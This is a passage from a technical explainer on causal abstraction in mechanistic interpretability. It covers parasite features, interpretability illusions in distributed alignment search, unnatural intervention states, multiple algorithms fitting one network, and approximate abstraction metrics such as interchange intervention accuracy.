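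The difference between the two runs came from a neuron that affects nothing, and the change in output came from a direction unrelated to gender. Only the map connects the neuron to the direction. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a **parasite feature**.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

A parasite feature requires two directions. A **discriminative direction** separates the inputs into two groups, with all the states from one group above some positive threshold and all the states from the other below the matching negative threshold. Along a **steering direction**, moving the state far enough one way always produces one behaviour, and moving it far enough the other way always produces the alternative. Sutter and colleagues prove that if a network has both directions, and the groups are sufficiently separate, some invertible linear map makes the feature that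 distinguishes the groups appear to control the behaviour. The two directions may be orthogonal, and the network need not connect them.

A rotation is often too weak for this trick because it has to read and write along the same direction. In the example, it can shift the verb number by at most 1, which is half the distance between the two genders. If both prompts were at −3 instead of −0.5, a shift of 1 would leave the verb singular.

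A general linear map has no such limit. It can replace the pair (gender, number) with (gender, number − 3 × gender) without losing information. The man at (−1, −3) becomes (−1, 0). To swap gender, we set the first variable to 1 and hold the second at 0. Translating back gives a verb number of 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, well into the plural region. The swap moves the base state along the number direction by three times the distance between the two states along the gender direction.

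The multiplier, here 3, must be large enough that a swap between groups moves every state past the opposite threshold, but small enough that a swap within a group doesn't change the output. Suppose the verb is reliably singular below −1 and plural above 1. A state at −3 must move 4 units to reach 1, and the genders are 2 units apart along the gender direction, so the multiplier must exceed 2. The same state is 2 units from −1, so with a multiplier of 3, nouns of the same gender must differ by less than two-thirds of a unit along the gender direction.

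The theorem's separation condition for a suitable multiplier to exist is that one ratio must exceed another. The first is the room that every state has before it crosses a threshold, divided by the spread within a group. The second is the distance that a swap between groups may have to cover, divided by the distance between the groups.

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. Since a rotation cannot amplify anything, the groups must already lie far apart compared with the distance to be covered along the steering direction. (Their proof uses the difference between the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way under their own definitions. The argument works with the sum.)

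Both theorems also require the network to give the algorithm's answer before any swap, a condition that Sutter and colleagues do not list. Their proofs show that a swap within a group leaves the network's output unchanged, so the output matches the algorithm's after the swap only if it matched before. If we swap one woman for another, the absurd rule predicts "are", but the model still outputs "is". Strictly speaking, the model does not implement the rule, and measuring its accuracy without swaps would show this.

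### Gender and verb number in trained models

Real language models represent gender, which they need to choose between "he" and "she", although they have no inert gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues looked for the absurd rule in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. They copied activations at the last word of the subject, and they trained their maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. For pairs of the same gender, they trained the maps to leave the odds unchanged, so the experiment tested whether a swap *changes* the verb as the rule predicts.

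One experiment compared a rotation with an only slightly more flexible map, which follows the rotation with an invertible linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates. The rotation had some effect, while the more flexible map gave strong control over the verb in many layers.

In Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map shifted the odds towards the predicted verb form about 17-fold in its best layer, and a rotation shifted them about 8-fold. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map shifted the odds about 12-fold. A rotation was therefore enough to link gender to verb number in at least one model, though nobody knows whether this case meets the conditions of the rotation theorem.

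### An earlier dispute about ignored directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already warned of a related problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which is that DAS can create a variable instead of finding one. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units with the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

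With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, copying the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But copying along the diagonal between the first two units gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit's value differs between the inputs, and copying along the diagonal transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive but can affect the output.

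Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". They measured how much a swap weakened the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference vanished on average. Earlier research had suggested that one block of units in layer 8 played little part in the task. Copying the whole block's activations between prompts with the names in opposite orders scored −8%, so the preference grew slightly. But when they used DAS to find a single direction inside the block and copied only the activations along it, the swap scored 46.7%.

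The block has 3,072 units but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the score fell to 13.5%. For comparison, they did the same to a direction in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, where they had independent evidence that the model stores the order of the names. That direction's score fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

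Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that using ignored directions is not in itself a fault. They applied the same test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier of *x*. Changes to the second and third units can cancel each other, so some combinations of the two do not affect the output. Removing this ignored part from the third unit's direction reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the genuine variable fails the test too. The directions in which a network's activations vary depend on its earlier layers, and they need not match the directions that later layers read.

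Wu and colleagues also objected that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

The reply succeeds against the removal test, but it doesn't explain why a direction scored 46.7% inside a block that scored −8%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. The rest of the GPT-2 block must therefore have had an effect of about −55 percentage points, which a swap along the learned direction leaves out.

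On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz report that DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. They trace most of this excess to the standard training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they changed the objective to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A high score from a learned direction may therefore reflect the training objective more than where the network keeps a variable.

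Sutter and colleagues attribute the fault to the connection between the gender direction and the verb-number direction. A model uses gender, but not to choose between "is" and "are", and it uses the verb-number direction for the number of the subject. Later layers may use both directions, so removing the parts they ignore could miss the false positive entirely.

It is hard to say when two directions are causally unrelated. Sutter and colleagues offer two informal signs: the features have no connection in the training data, or moving along one direction does not affect what the other does. The first sign works for gender and verb number because we know English grammar. It helps less with a variable whose role in the network is disputed.

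### States that no input produces

In the three-unit network, the swap along the diagonal set the second unit to 2, although that unit is 0 on every input. Swapping single units can also create states that no input produces. This happened in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality when the experimenter aligned B1 with H1 alone. Copying H1 from a source whose first pair is (1, 0) into a base whose first pair is (0, 1) left H1 and H2 both at 1, so their sum *p* was 2. The output still happened to match the circuit's.

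Adding one unit to the network could break that match without changing the output on any of the 16 real inputs. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(p − 1), which is 0 on all of those inputs, and has a large positive weight to the output. The swap would then produce the wrong answer whenever the second pair differs, because the new unit would make the output positive. The result of the swap can therefore depend on a part of the network that has no effect on its ordinary behaviour.

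Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps often create states outside the natural range. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius *r*, a swap can combine the first coordinate of a state on the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a state on its top edge. The resulting state lies about 1.4 *r* from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, some states will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also reports such divergence in three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

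When a swap produces a state that differs from natural ones, whether the difference matters depends on the claim the swap is meant to support. If later layers ignore the difference, it is harmless to a claim about what those layers compute overall. It is harmful if the new state activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrated this with a small circuit of three ReLU units. They added the average difference between the states of classes A and B to states of class B, which changed the output to A as intended. But in one of the two cases they worked through, the entire effect came from a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs of either class. The experiment therefore appeared to explain how the circuit recognises class A, but it relied on a mechanism the circuit never uses on natural inputs.

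An unnatural state can also produce unexpected behavior in contexts that the experiment does not test. When Grant and colleagues extended the circuit, the same altered state gave the expected answer A in one context and an unrelated answer C in another. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

Their partial remedy is to train the alignment to produce more natural states:

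1. For each swap, work out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards.
2. Find natural inputs on which the variables have exactly those values, and average the network's states on them.
3. Penalise the alignment for producing a state far from this average.

With a small penalty of this kind, Boundless DAS kept its accuracy on a seven-billion-parameter language model, while the altered states became more natural. In a small synthetic task, Grant and colleagues replaced the usual objective with a version of the penalty. Divergence along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the alignment transferred better to classes outside its training set.

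Grant and colleagues stress that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Parasite features reveal another limit, which is that a state can look natural even though the given input would never produce it. For example, a swap that pushes a singular sentence into the plural region may produce a state that the model often reaches, but only with plural subjects such as "keys".

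### Checking a suspected variable

Because it is implausible that gender controls verb number, Sutter and colleagues also tested a variable from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that many researchers would find plausible. The variable is whether an addition carries a 1 to the tens column, as 27 + 64 does because 7 + 4 = 11. If Llama-3.1-8B stores this variable, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

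The model gets more than 99% of such sums right, but researchers had failed to align the carry variable using a rotation. Sutter and colleagues succeeded with the slightly more flexible map. Three checks count against the conclusion that the carry variable had been there all along and the earlier maps were too simple to find it.

The flexible map yields a two-dimensional space that can be plotted. In layer 20, where the alignment worked best, the researchers moved randomly chosen sums to points throughout this space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a middle region where the answer did not change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay on either side, along the other diagonal. The results for gender and verb number were similar.

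For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region where the model produces the matching verb form. The same line can therefore separate both the prompts and the outputs, as one would expect if the model uses a prompt's position to choose the verb.

The regions also give evidence about the carry. Setting a real carry variable to 1 should not change a sum that already carries, but the steering direction apparently adds 10 to whatever answer the model would otherwise give. This difference seems to be better evidence than the right angle between the two diagonals, because a linear map can change the angles between directions.

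The second check is *ablation*, which removes the subspace and tests whether the network can still do the task without it. A swap shows only whether changing the subspace is enough to change the output. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for the carry lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The discovered subspace may matter slightly more than a random one, but Llama can evidently add almost perfectly without it. Gender and verb number have no equivalent test, since the model never followed that rule.

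A small drop after a part is removed does not prove that the part is unused. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for missing components. Removal can also have little effect without compensation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes networks in which two or more parts carry the same information, so that removing any one of them leaves the decision unchanged, although swapping any one changes it. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares swapping and ablation on the same parts of a pretrained model and finds a gap between their effects in all five cases, from 0.224 to 0.852, so neither can substitute for the other.

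Removing a single direction is an especially weak test, because the information may remain elsewhere in the layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) checks for this by training a new probe on what is left after the removal. In one small transformer, the new probe was as accurate as the old one, at 1.000. The paper therefore recommends removing a whole subspace and comparing the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. Sutter and colleagues made this comparison, and their result counts against the claim that Llama's addition depends on the subspace they found. They acknowledge, however, that the model could still store a carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

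The third check is to train the same kind of map on a link that the network almost certainly does not use. Sutter and colleagues kept the distinction between sums with and without a carry, but trained the map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. For every number, it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 because of a carry. Success with 10 is therefore little evidence that the model has a carry variable, since the map would probably have succeeded anyway, though the model may still have one.

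A further control used short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Llama's sentiment label should depend on the adjectives, but the researchers trained a map to make it depend on the topic, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. After swaps between the two topics, the intended label became about 37 times more likely relative to the other. None of the nouns or adjectives in the test sentences appeared in the map's training data, so requiring an alignment to generalise to new words would not have exposed this false positive.

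## When several algorithms fit the same network

Even if an alignment passes all of these checks, a second algorithm may also pass them on the same network. Often this is harmless. The trained equality network matched an algorithm that stores both equality judgements and, almost as well, one that stores only the first pair's judgement. The second algorithm is the first with B2 removed, so that C depends directly on B1, A3 and A4. Any network that implements the fuller version also implements the shorter one, so nobody has to choose between them.

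Two algorithms are rivals if they posit different intermediate steps and neither is a coarser description of the other. When two rivals fit the same network, it is much less clear what the experimenter has learned.

### Three circuits in one network

Several algorithms can pass the test on the same network even without exotic mappings. In the equality task with 0s and 1s, for example, a network could copy its four inputs into hidden units K1 to K4 and then, in a single step, output 1 if the number of 1s among them is even. This network implements the XNOR circuit if K1 and K2 together stand for B1, and K3 and K4 for B2. It also implements the circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 if K1 is grouped with K3, and K2 with K4. A third circuit, found the same way, pairs A1 with A4 and A2 with A3.

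With 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source, swapping the first gate of each circuit gives:

| First gate compares | Units copied | Hidden layer after the swap | Network's output | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | K1, K2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 and A3 | K1, K3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and A4 | K1, K4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every other swap matches too, because however we pair the four units, the number of 1s is even exactly when the units match in both pairs or differ in both. All three circuits are therefore constructive abstractions of the network, with an IIA of 100% and no translation.

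The network probably compares the inputs in none of these three ways before its last step. K1 and K2 together determine whether A1 equals A2, and the output depends on them only through that fact, which is all the definition requires. A finer description, "store four inputs, then check whether the number of 1s is even", also satisfies the definition, and all three circuits are coarser versions of it.

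These rivals don't fit the hand-built network. Its first hidden layer doesn't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), so no map of that layer, however flexible, can recover whether A1 equals A3.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for cases where several algorithms fit the same network. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one algorithm meets a given set of criteria for a valid explanation. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations instead of sampling them.

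Some researchers first look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret what its units compute. Others start from an algorithm and search the network for a match, as in DAS. Neither strategy gave a unique answer when tested on a tiny network with a Boolean task. The first found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. The second found several algorithms that matched the same network, and one algorithm that matched it in several places. The searches covered every candidate, so too few tests cannot explain the multiple answers. It is less certain whether large trained networks would also give multiple answers, because the tiny network's task has few inputs with which to tell candidates apart.

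### Two inputs that are always equal

Jørgensen describes a still simpler case in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A model has two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

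The candidate abstraction is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. Jørgensen maps X3 to Y2 and X5 to Y3, which is reasonable, but he maps X2, the input that has no effect on the output, to Y1. The abstraction therefore attributes the output to X2. He then applies the usual intervention test.

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Model, translated to (Y1, Y2, Y3) | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
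| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | fix X3 and Y2 at 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | fix X3 and Y2 at 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not among the allowed inputs | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The abstraction passes on both permitted inputs but fails on (1, 0). Changing X2 alone would have revealed the error, but that change produces an input outside the permitted set.

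A commenter on Jørgensen's post argued that an explanation should come with a condition on the inputs, here "X1 = X2". Networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive and fail on a few contrived ones, and the commenter wanted to be able to explain the typical case. Jørgensen agreed that the condition makes the abstraction's predictions correct, but denied that it makes the abstraction a good explanation of the mechanism, even on the two inputs that satisfy it. He argued that X2 does not cause the output in the model, and that restricting the inputs only hides the error.

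Jørgensen seems right about this, but we can state the abstraction without the falsehood by letting Y1 stand for the value that the two inputs share. "The output copies the shared value" is true on the permitted inputs and does not identify either input as the cause. The condition X1 = X2 supports only that weaker claim.

Another commenter pointed out that the difficulty is very general. Given any abstraction that holds on *n* inputs, one can build a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but follows a different rule on input *n* + 1. Jørgensen found this unsurprising, since nobody should expect an abstraction to guarantee anything about inputs it does not cover. But a failure on a new input can mean either that the abstraction described the mechanism correctly only for the earlier inputs, as may be the case in the second model, or that it was wrong from the start, as in Jørgensen's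 own example.

### Sixty-four candidates for one network

A case much like X1 and X2 arises in ordinary training data whenever two input features always occur together. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built such a case and worked out which interventions resolve it.

Each image in their task shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits of 5 or more count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit, and a large one selects the right. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is large. In the images an auditor observes, large digits are always red and small digits always green.

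The researchers designed the networks so that a separate part reads each digit and reports a single bit, and the rest of the network computes the answer from the three bits. This removes any doubt about the alignment. What remains unknown is how each bit depends on the digit. There are four possibilities, and the observed images are consistent with all of them:

| The bit reports | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
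|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| large and red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four rows agree in the first and last columns, which are the only cases that occur. With three digits there are 4³ = 64 candidate abstractions, and adding more images of the same kind would never eliminate any of them. They are competing abstractions, because a bit that encodes size and a bit that encodes colour are different intermediate steps.

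Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can conclude from observation. Suppose two candidates fit the data equally well but disagree about 60% of the possible interventions. An auditor would see the same data whichever candidate is true, so her method would give the same answer in both cases. That answer must be wrong about at least 30% of the interventions in one of them. For these networks the limit was 36%, averaged over images, for interventions that change at most two features. High accuracy did not show that the intended abstraction, in which every bit encodes size, was correct. The networks that had learned to read colour scored 100% on images of the observed kind, yet the intended abstraction mispredicted 52% of the interventions on them.

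Interventions can distinguish between the candidate algorithms. Suppose the pointer selects the right digit, a red 9. Recolouring the 9 green leaves the output at 1 if the digit's bit reports size or "large or red", and changes it to 0 otherwise. Replacing the 9 with a small red digit then distinguishes between the two remaining possibilities. The left digit affects the answer only after the pointer is changed, so testing it requires that extra step.

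The researchers automate this reasoning:

1. List all the candidates that fit the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two surviving candidates predict different outputs. In this version, the cost is the number of features changed.
3. Carry it out on the network, and discard every candidate that predicted wrongly.
4. Stop when the survivors agree about every allowed intervention up to a chosen cost.

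If the true abstraction was on the list, step 3 never removes it. So once the remaining candidates all agree, each also agrees with the network on every intervention up to that cost, including those nobody has run. The auditor can verify that the procedure has finished without knowing which candidate is true. If the list contains the true abstraction, this certificate covers each intervention individually and with certainty, whereas Asiaee's certificates bound an average over a declared population of swaps and carry a small chance of error.

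The procedure never needed more than six interventions when it could edit only the image and change at most two features. Six yes-or-no answers are also the fewest that can distinguish 64 possibilities in the worst case. The researchers audited 50 networks on 50 images each and checked the certificates by running every allowed intervention. All the certificates were correct in the 53,496 runs where a candidate matched the network. A version with continuous shades of ink, and therefore infinitely many candidates, gave the same result within a small tolerance in 1,728 runs.

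Ten of the 50 networks were built so that the list would be wrong. In these, the pointer's bit encoded the pointer's size, but the output depended instead on a second reading of the pointer, based on colour. For edits to the image, the procedure certified that the network reads the pointer's colour, which correctly predicts its outputs. When interchange interventions on the bits were also allowed, no candidate fitted, because changing the pointer's bit had no effect. The procedure still finished every time and issued a void certificate. It runs only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and every candidate implied that the pointer's bit matters. Twenty additional interventions chosen at random exposed 93% of the void certificates.

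Researchers who study a trained language model can rarely be sure that their list of candidate algorithms is complete. They also lack the convenient single bits, so they would first have to learn an alignment, with the risks that brings. The result is best understood as a method for choosing among algorithms that someone has already thought of.

### What "the algorithm" could refer to

One response to these cases is to drop the assumption that a system runs a single algorithm. The copying network implements three circuits, and on this view there is no further question about which one it really runs. That seems correct for this network, since there is little reason to think that any particular pairing happens inside it. But the response goes too far as a general policy, because it matters whether the digit networks read size or colour, and a few edited images settle that question.

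In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that there is a well-defined measure of how faithfully an explanation fits a network. But such a measure can give two competing explanations the same score, as IIA does with the three circuits, so their thesis could be true of a network that contains several explanations.

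A middle position is that the phrase names a class of models that agree under every intervention of some stated kind. Khanzadeh and colleagues show that, for a given limit on the cost of interventions, no method can do more than identify this class. Raising the limit, or allowing new kinds of intervention, divides the class further. For the ten special networks, "It reads the pointer's colour" was in the right class when only image edits counted, but not when internal swaps counted too. An advantage of this position is that it makes explicit what the claim depends on.

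The class view has trouble with models that do not share their variables. Copying K1 and K2 together has a counterpart in only one of the three circuits, so the circuits never make conflicting predictions about the same operation. Requiring exact agreement is also demanding. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the strict equivalence in causal abstraction makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations, and suggests using distances instead, since networks compute with real numbers.

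Simplicity, the criterion usually proposed for selecting a single algorithm, doesn't help here. The three circuits are identical except for the order of their inputs, and a bit that encodes size is exactly as simple as one that encodes colour. When competing algorithms need maps of different complexity, the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues described applies again.

Testing the explanations on new inputs works better. The input (1, 0) reveals the error about X2, a small red digit distinguishes size from colour, and the three circuits give different results once there is a third kind of object. But a failed prediction does not always refute the earlier explanation, because a network may handle a new input by a mechanism that it did not use on the old ones, as the second commenter's construction shows.

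For the copying network, one can also prefer the finer description from which all three competing algorithms follow. It explains why each algorithm passes, whereas none of the three explains why the others pass. But always preferring a finer description would eventually lead to the complete wiring of the network, since no algorithm describes a network in more detail. How much detail to keep depends on which interventions one wants to predict.

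## Approximate abstraction and where it breaks down

Researchers rarely find an algorithm that exactly fits a large trained network, although several can exactly fit a small one. For example, the best account of Llama's month arithmetic predicted the effect of a swap only about 40% of the time in some tests. In 2018, Beckers and Halpern had already named approximate abstraction as the next notion to work out, because the mappings between levels are only approximately correct in most real settings.

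### How far apart the two routes end

Under the exact definition, intervening on the system and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, ask instead how far apart the two results are. They assume a distance *d* between states of the algorithm and take the largest distance over all inputs *u* and all allowed interventions *i*:

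error(L, H) = max over *u* and *i* of d( τ(Run(L_i, u)), Run(H_ω(i), u) )

H is an α-approximate abstraction of L if this error is at most α. Setting α to 0 gives back the exact definition.

The running example is a climate model. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid over the Pacific. The high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and another for the temperature pattern, which can take the value El Niño. The high-level model predicts the temperature pattern only roughly, and α limits how wrong it can be.

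Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of *d* open. If a model includes people's gender and height, a researcher who cares only about height can give errors about gender zero weight. The same model may then be an excellent approximation for her and a poor one for a colleague who cares about gender.

They also offer gentler alternatives to the worst case. These differ in how they combine the results, as does interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

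| Measure | Over inputs | Over interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance | worst case | worst case |
| Expected distance | average | worst case |
| Risk of a serious error | share of inputs with a distance of at least β | worst case |
| Expected distance with an intervention distribution | average | average over the low-level versions of each high-level intervention, then worst case |
| IIA | average | average |

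Geiger and colleagues put all such choices into one formula:

score = S over I ~ P of [ Sim( τ(Run(L_I)), Run(H_ω(I)) ) ]

Sim compares two states of the algorithm, P gives the probability of each intervention, and S is a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. The user also picks a cutoff η that the score must exceed. (Geiger and colleagues call Sim a distance but require the score to be above η, which makes sense only if higher values mean a closer match.) For IIA, Sim is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, S is the mean, and P is a distribution over swaps. If S were the minimum, a single failed swap would make the score 0.

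One of their examples approximates the addition of whole numbers by a model that adds only multiples of ten. The mapping rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the true sum of 42 rounds to 40, while the simpler model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations, and 0 otherwise, so the mean error is 4.5.

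### When the errors fall in one place

An average hides more when the errors follow a pattern. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, aligning B1 with H1 alone gives a match for 11 of the 16 combinations of first pairs. Sorting the combinations by whether they include the first pair (0, 1) gives:

| First pairs | Matches | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is (0, 1) | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| The source's is (0, 1) | 1 of 4 | 25% |
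| Only the base's is (0, 1) | 1 of 3 | 33% |

H1 is 0 both when the first pair is (0, 1) and when it matches, so copying H1 from a source with first pair (0, 1) transfers the wrong judgement. If the base has this first pair, H2 stays at 1 after the swap, so copying a 0 into H1 can't make the pair count as matching. The two successes in the lower rows are poor evidence for the alignment, because in one both first pairs are (0, 1) and the swap changes nothing, while the other depends on a state that no input produces.

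An alignment that failed at random on 5 swaps out of 16 would have the same IIA of 68.75% but call for a different remedy. Here the experimenter needs to add H2 to the alignment, but she can't tell that from the overall score. H1 does indicate whether the objects differ for first pairs other than (0, 1), so her only mistake is to extend the claim to all inputs.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find such patterns:

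1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment by any standard method, such as distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Draw a graph with a point for each input, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions have the predicted effect. Look for large groups in which nearly every pair is connected, and put the remaining inputs in another bucket.
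4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

In a perfect group, every pair would be connected. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* had already searched for the largest such group among 1,000 examples of a language task. Finding the largest group is computationally hard in general, so Li and colleagues use a fast approximate search and accept groups in which 98% of the pairs are connected.

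In the hand-built network, with B1 aligned to H1, the twelve inputs whose first pair is not (0, 1) form one fully connected group. The other four form a second, with no connections between the two groups, so the method would expose the fault. But a perfect score within a group can be uninformative. The four inputs in the second group all have the same value of B1 and the same value of H1, so swapping either value between them changes nothing.

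Li and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to evaluate "(*a* and *b*) or *c*", where *a*, *b* and *c* are simple facts about which input symbols are equal. They deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. DAS aligned this variable with one location in the seventh layer, with an IIA of about 78%. The graph separated the inputs where "*a* and *b*" is false from those where it is true. When "*a* and *b*" is false, the answer is just *c*, so this location evidently carried *c*.

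Based on this result, they next tried the variable "*a* and *b*" and found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere. Applying the method again separated *a* from *b*. They conclude that the model uses "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" rather than the equivalent "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)". The alignment for "*a* and *b*" supports this conclusion, but a good fit for one algorithm does not rule out another. They also report high IIA inside both of the original buckets, but the answer is "true" whenever "*a* and *b*" is true, so agreement in those cases is nearly automatic.

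In the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the model uses the relevant statement's position to find the answer. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The well-explained bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, which matches a weakness earlier researchers found by inspecting each position. A classifier that used only the position picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, while one that used features of the model's activations reached 98%.

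The third test concerned an alignment that researchers had hoped would separate the language spoken in a city from related facts, such as the country, in Llama-3.1-8B. The alignment's IIA on new data was only 14.3%, but Li and colleagues found buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of around 98%. They rightly take this as a sign of failure, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so even a part of the network with no effect would pass.

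The method therefore helps identify where a hypothesis fails. Before accepting a high score within a bucket, though, a researcher should check that the variable takes different values there and that the predicted output changes with it.

### Explaining fewer inputs more accurately

Once researchers know which inputs an algorithm fits, they can restrict it to those inputs and use other algorithms for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. They wrote seven small algorithms, each with one intermediate variable that held one of the three numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. They ran DAS for each algorithm in each of the model's twelve layers.

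Each number could be located separately up to the fourth layer, but by the eleventh only the total could be found. In between, the scores changed gradually and no partial sum fitted perfectly. Of these, *x* + *y* fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to *z* when it processes *y*. The algorithm that stores the total fitted perfectly in every layer, but this is uninformative because a subspace that carries everything relevant to the answer will pass that test whether or not the model has added anything yet.

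Pîslar and colleagues infer that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore propose a combined algorithm that uses different intermediate variables for different inputs, and none for inputs that no algorithm explains. They measure the *strength* of such a hypothesis by the number of inputs to which it assigns some internal structure, and its *faithfulness* by IIA. An algorithm with no internal structure is trivially faithful, and each added step could be wrong, so strength trades off against faithfulness. On this task and a second one in Boolean logic, the combined algorithms explained more inputs than the single algorithms at every level of faithfulness.

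The alignment of B1 with H1 involves the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. We can apply it to all 16 inputs with an IIA of 68.75%, or restrict it to 12 of them and get 100%.

The inference about the middle layers is less certain than the improvement in fit, because intermediate scores would also appear if the model carried a blurred version of *x* + *y* on *every* input. Combining algorithms is also risky because, with enough of them and no limit on the rule that assigns inputs to them, a researcher could assign each input to whichever algorithm happened to match. A simple rule that also works on new inputs is much better evidence, and the classifier in Li and colleagues' fourth step tests for such a rule.

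### The choice of inputs and interventions

Suppose that a share *r* of all inputs have (0, 1) as their first pair, and that the other three first pairs are equally common. Swaps of H1 fail only when exactly one of the two inputs has the first pair (0, 1), and in five-sixths of those cases. This gives

IIA = 1 − (5/3) · r · (1 − r)

| Share of inputs with first pair (0, 1) | IIA |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
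| 1% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 25% | 68.75% |
| 50% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 100% |

The network and the alignment are the same in every row. Even the ranking of two alignments can depend on *r*. An alignment that fails at random on 20% of swaps looks worse than H1 when *r* is 10% and better when *r* is 25%.

The choice of interventions matters in the same way. Asiaee treats fidelity when each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped as a different claim about the network from fidelity when each unit has a 50% chance.

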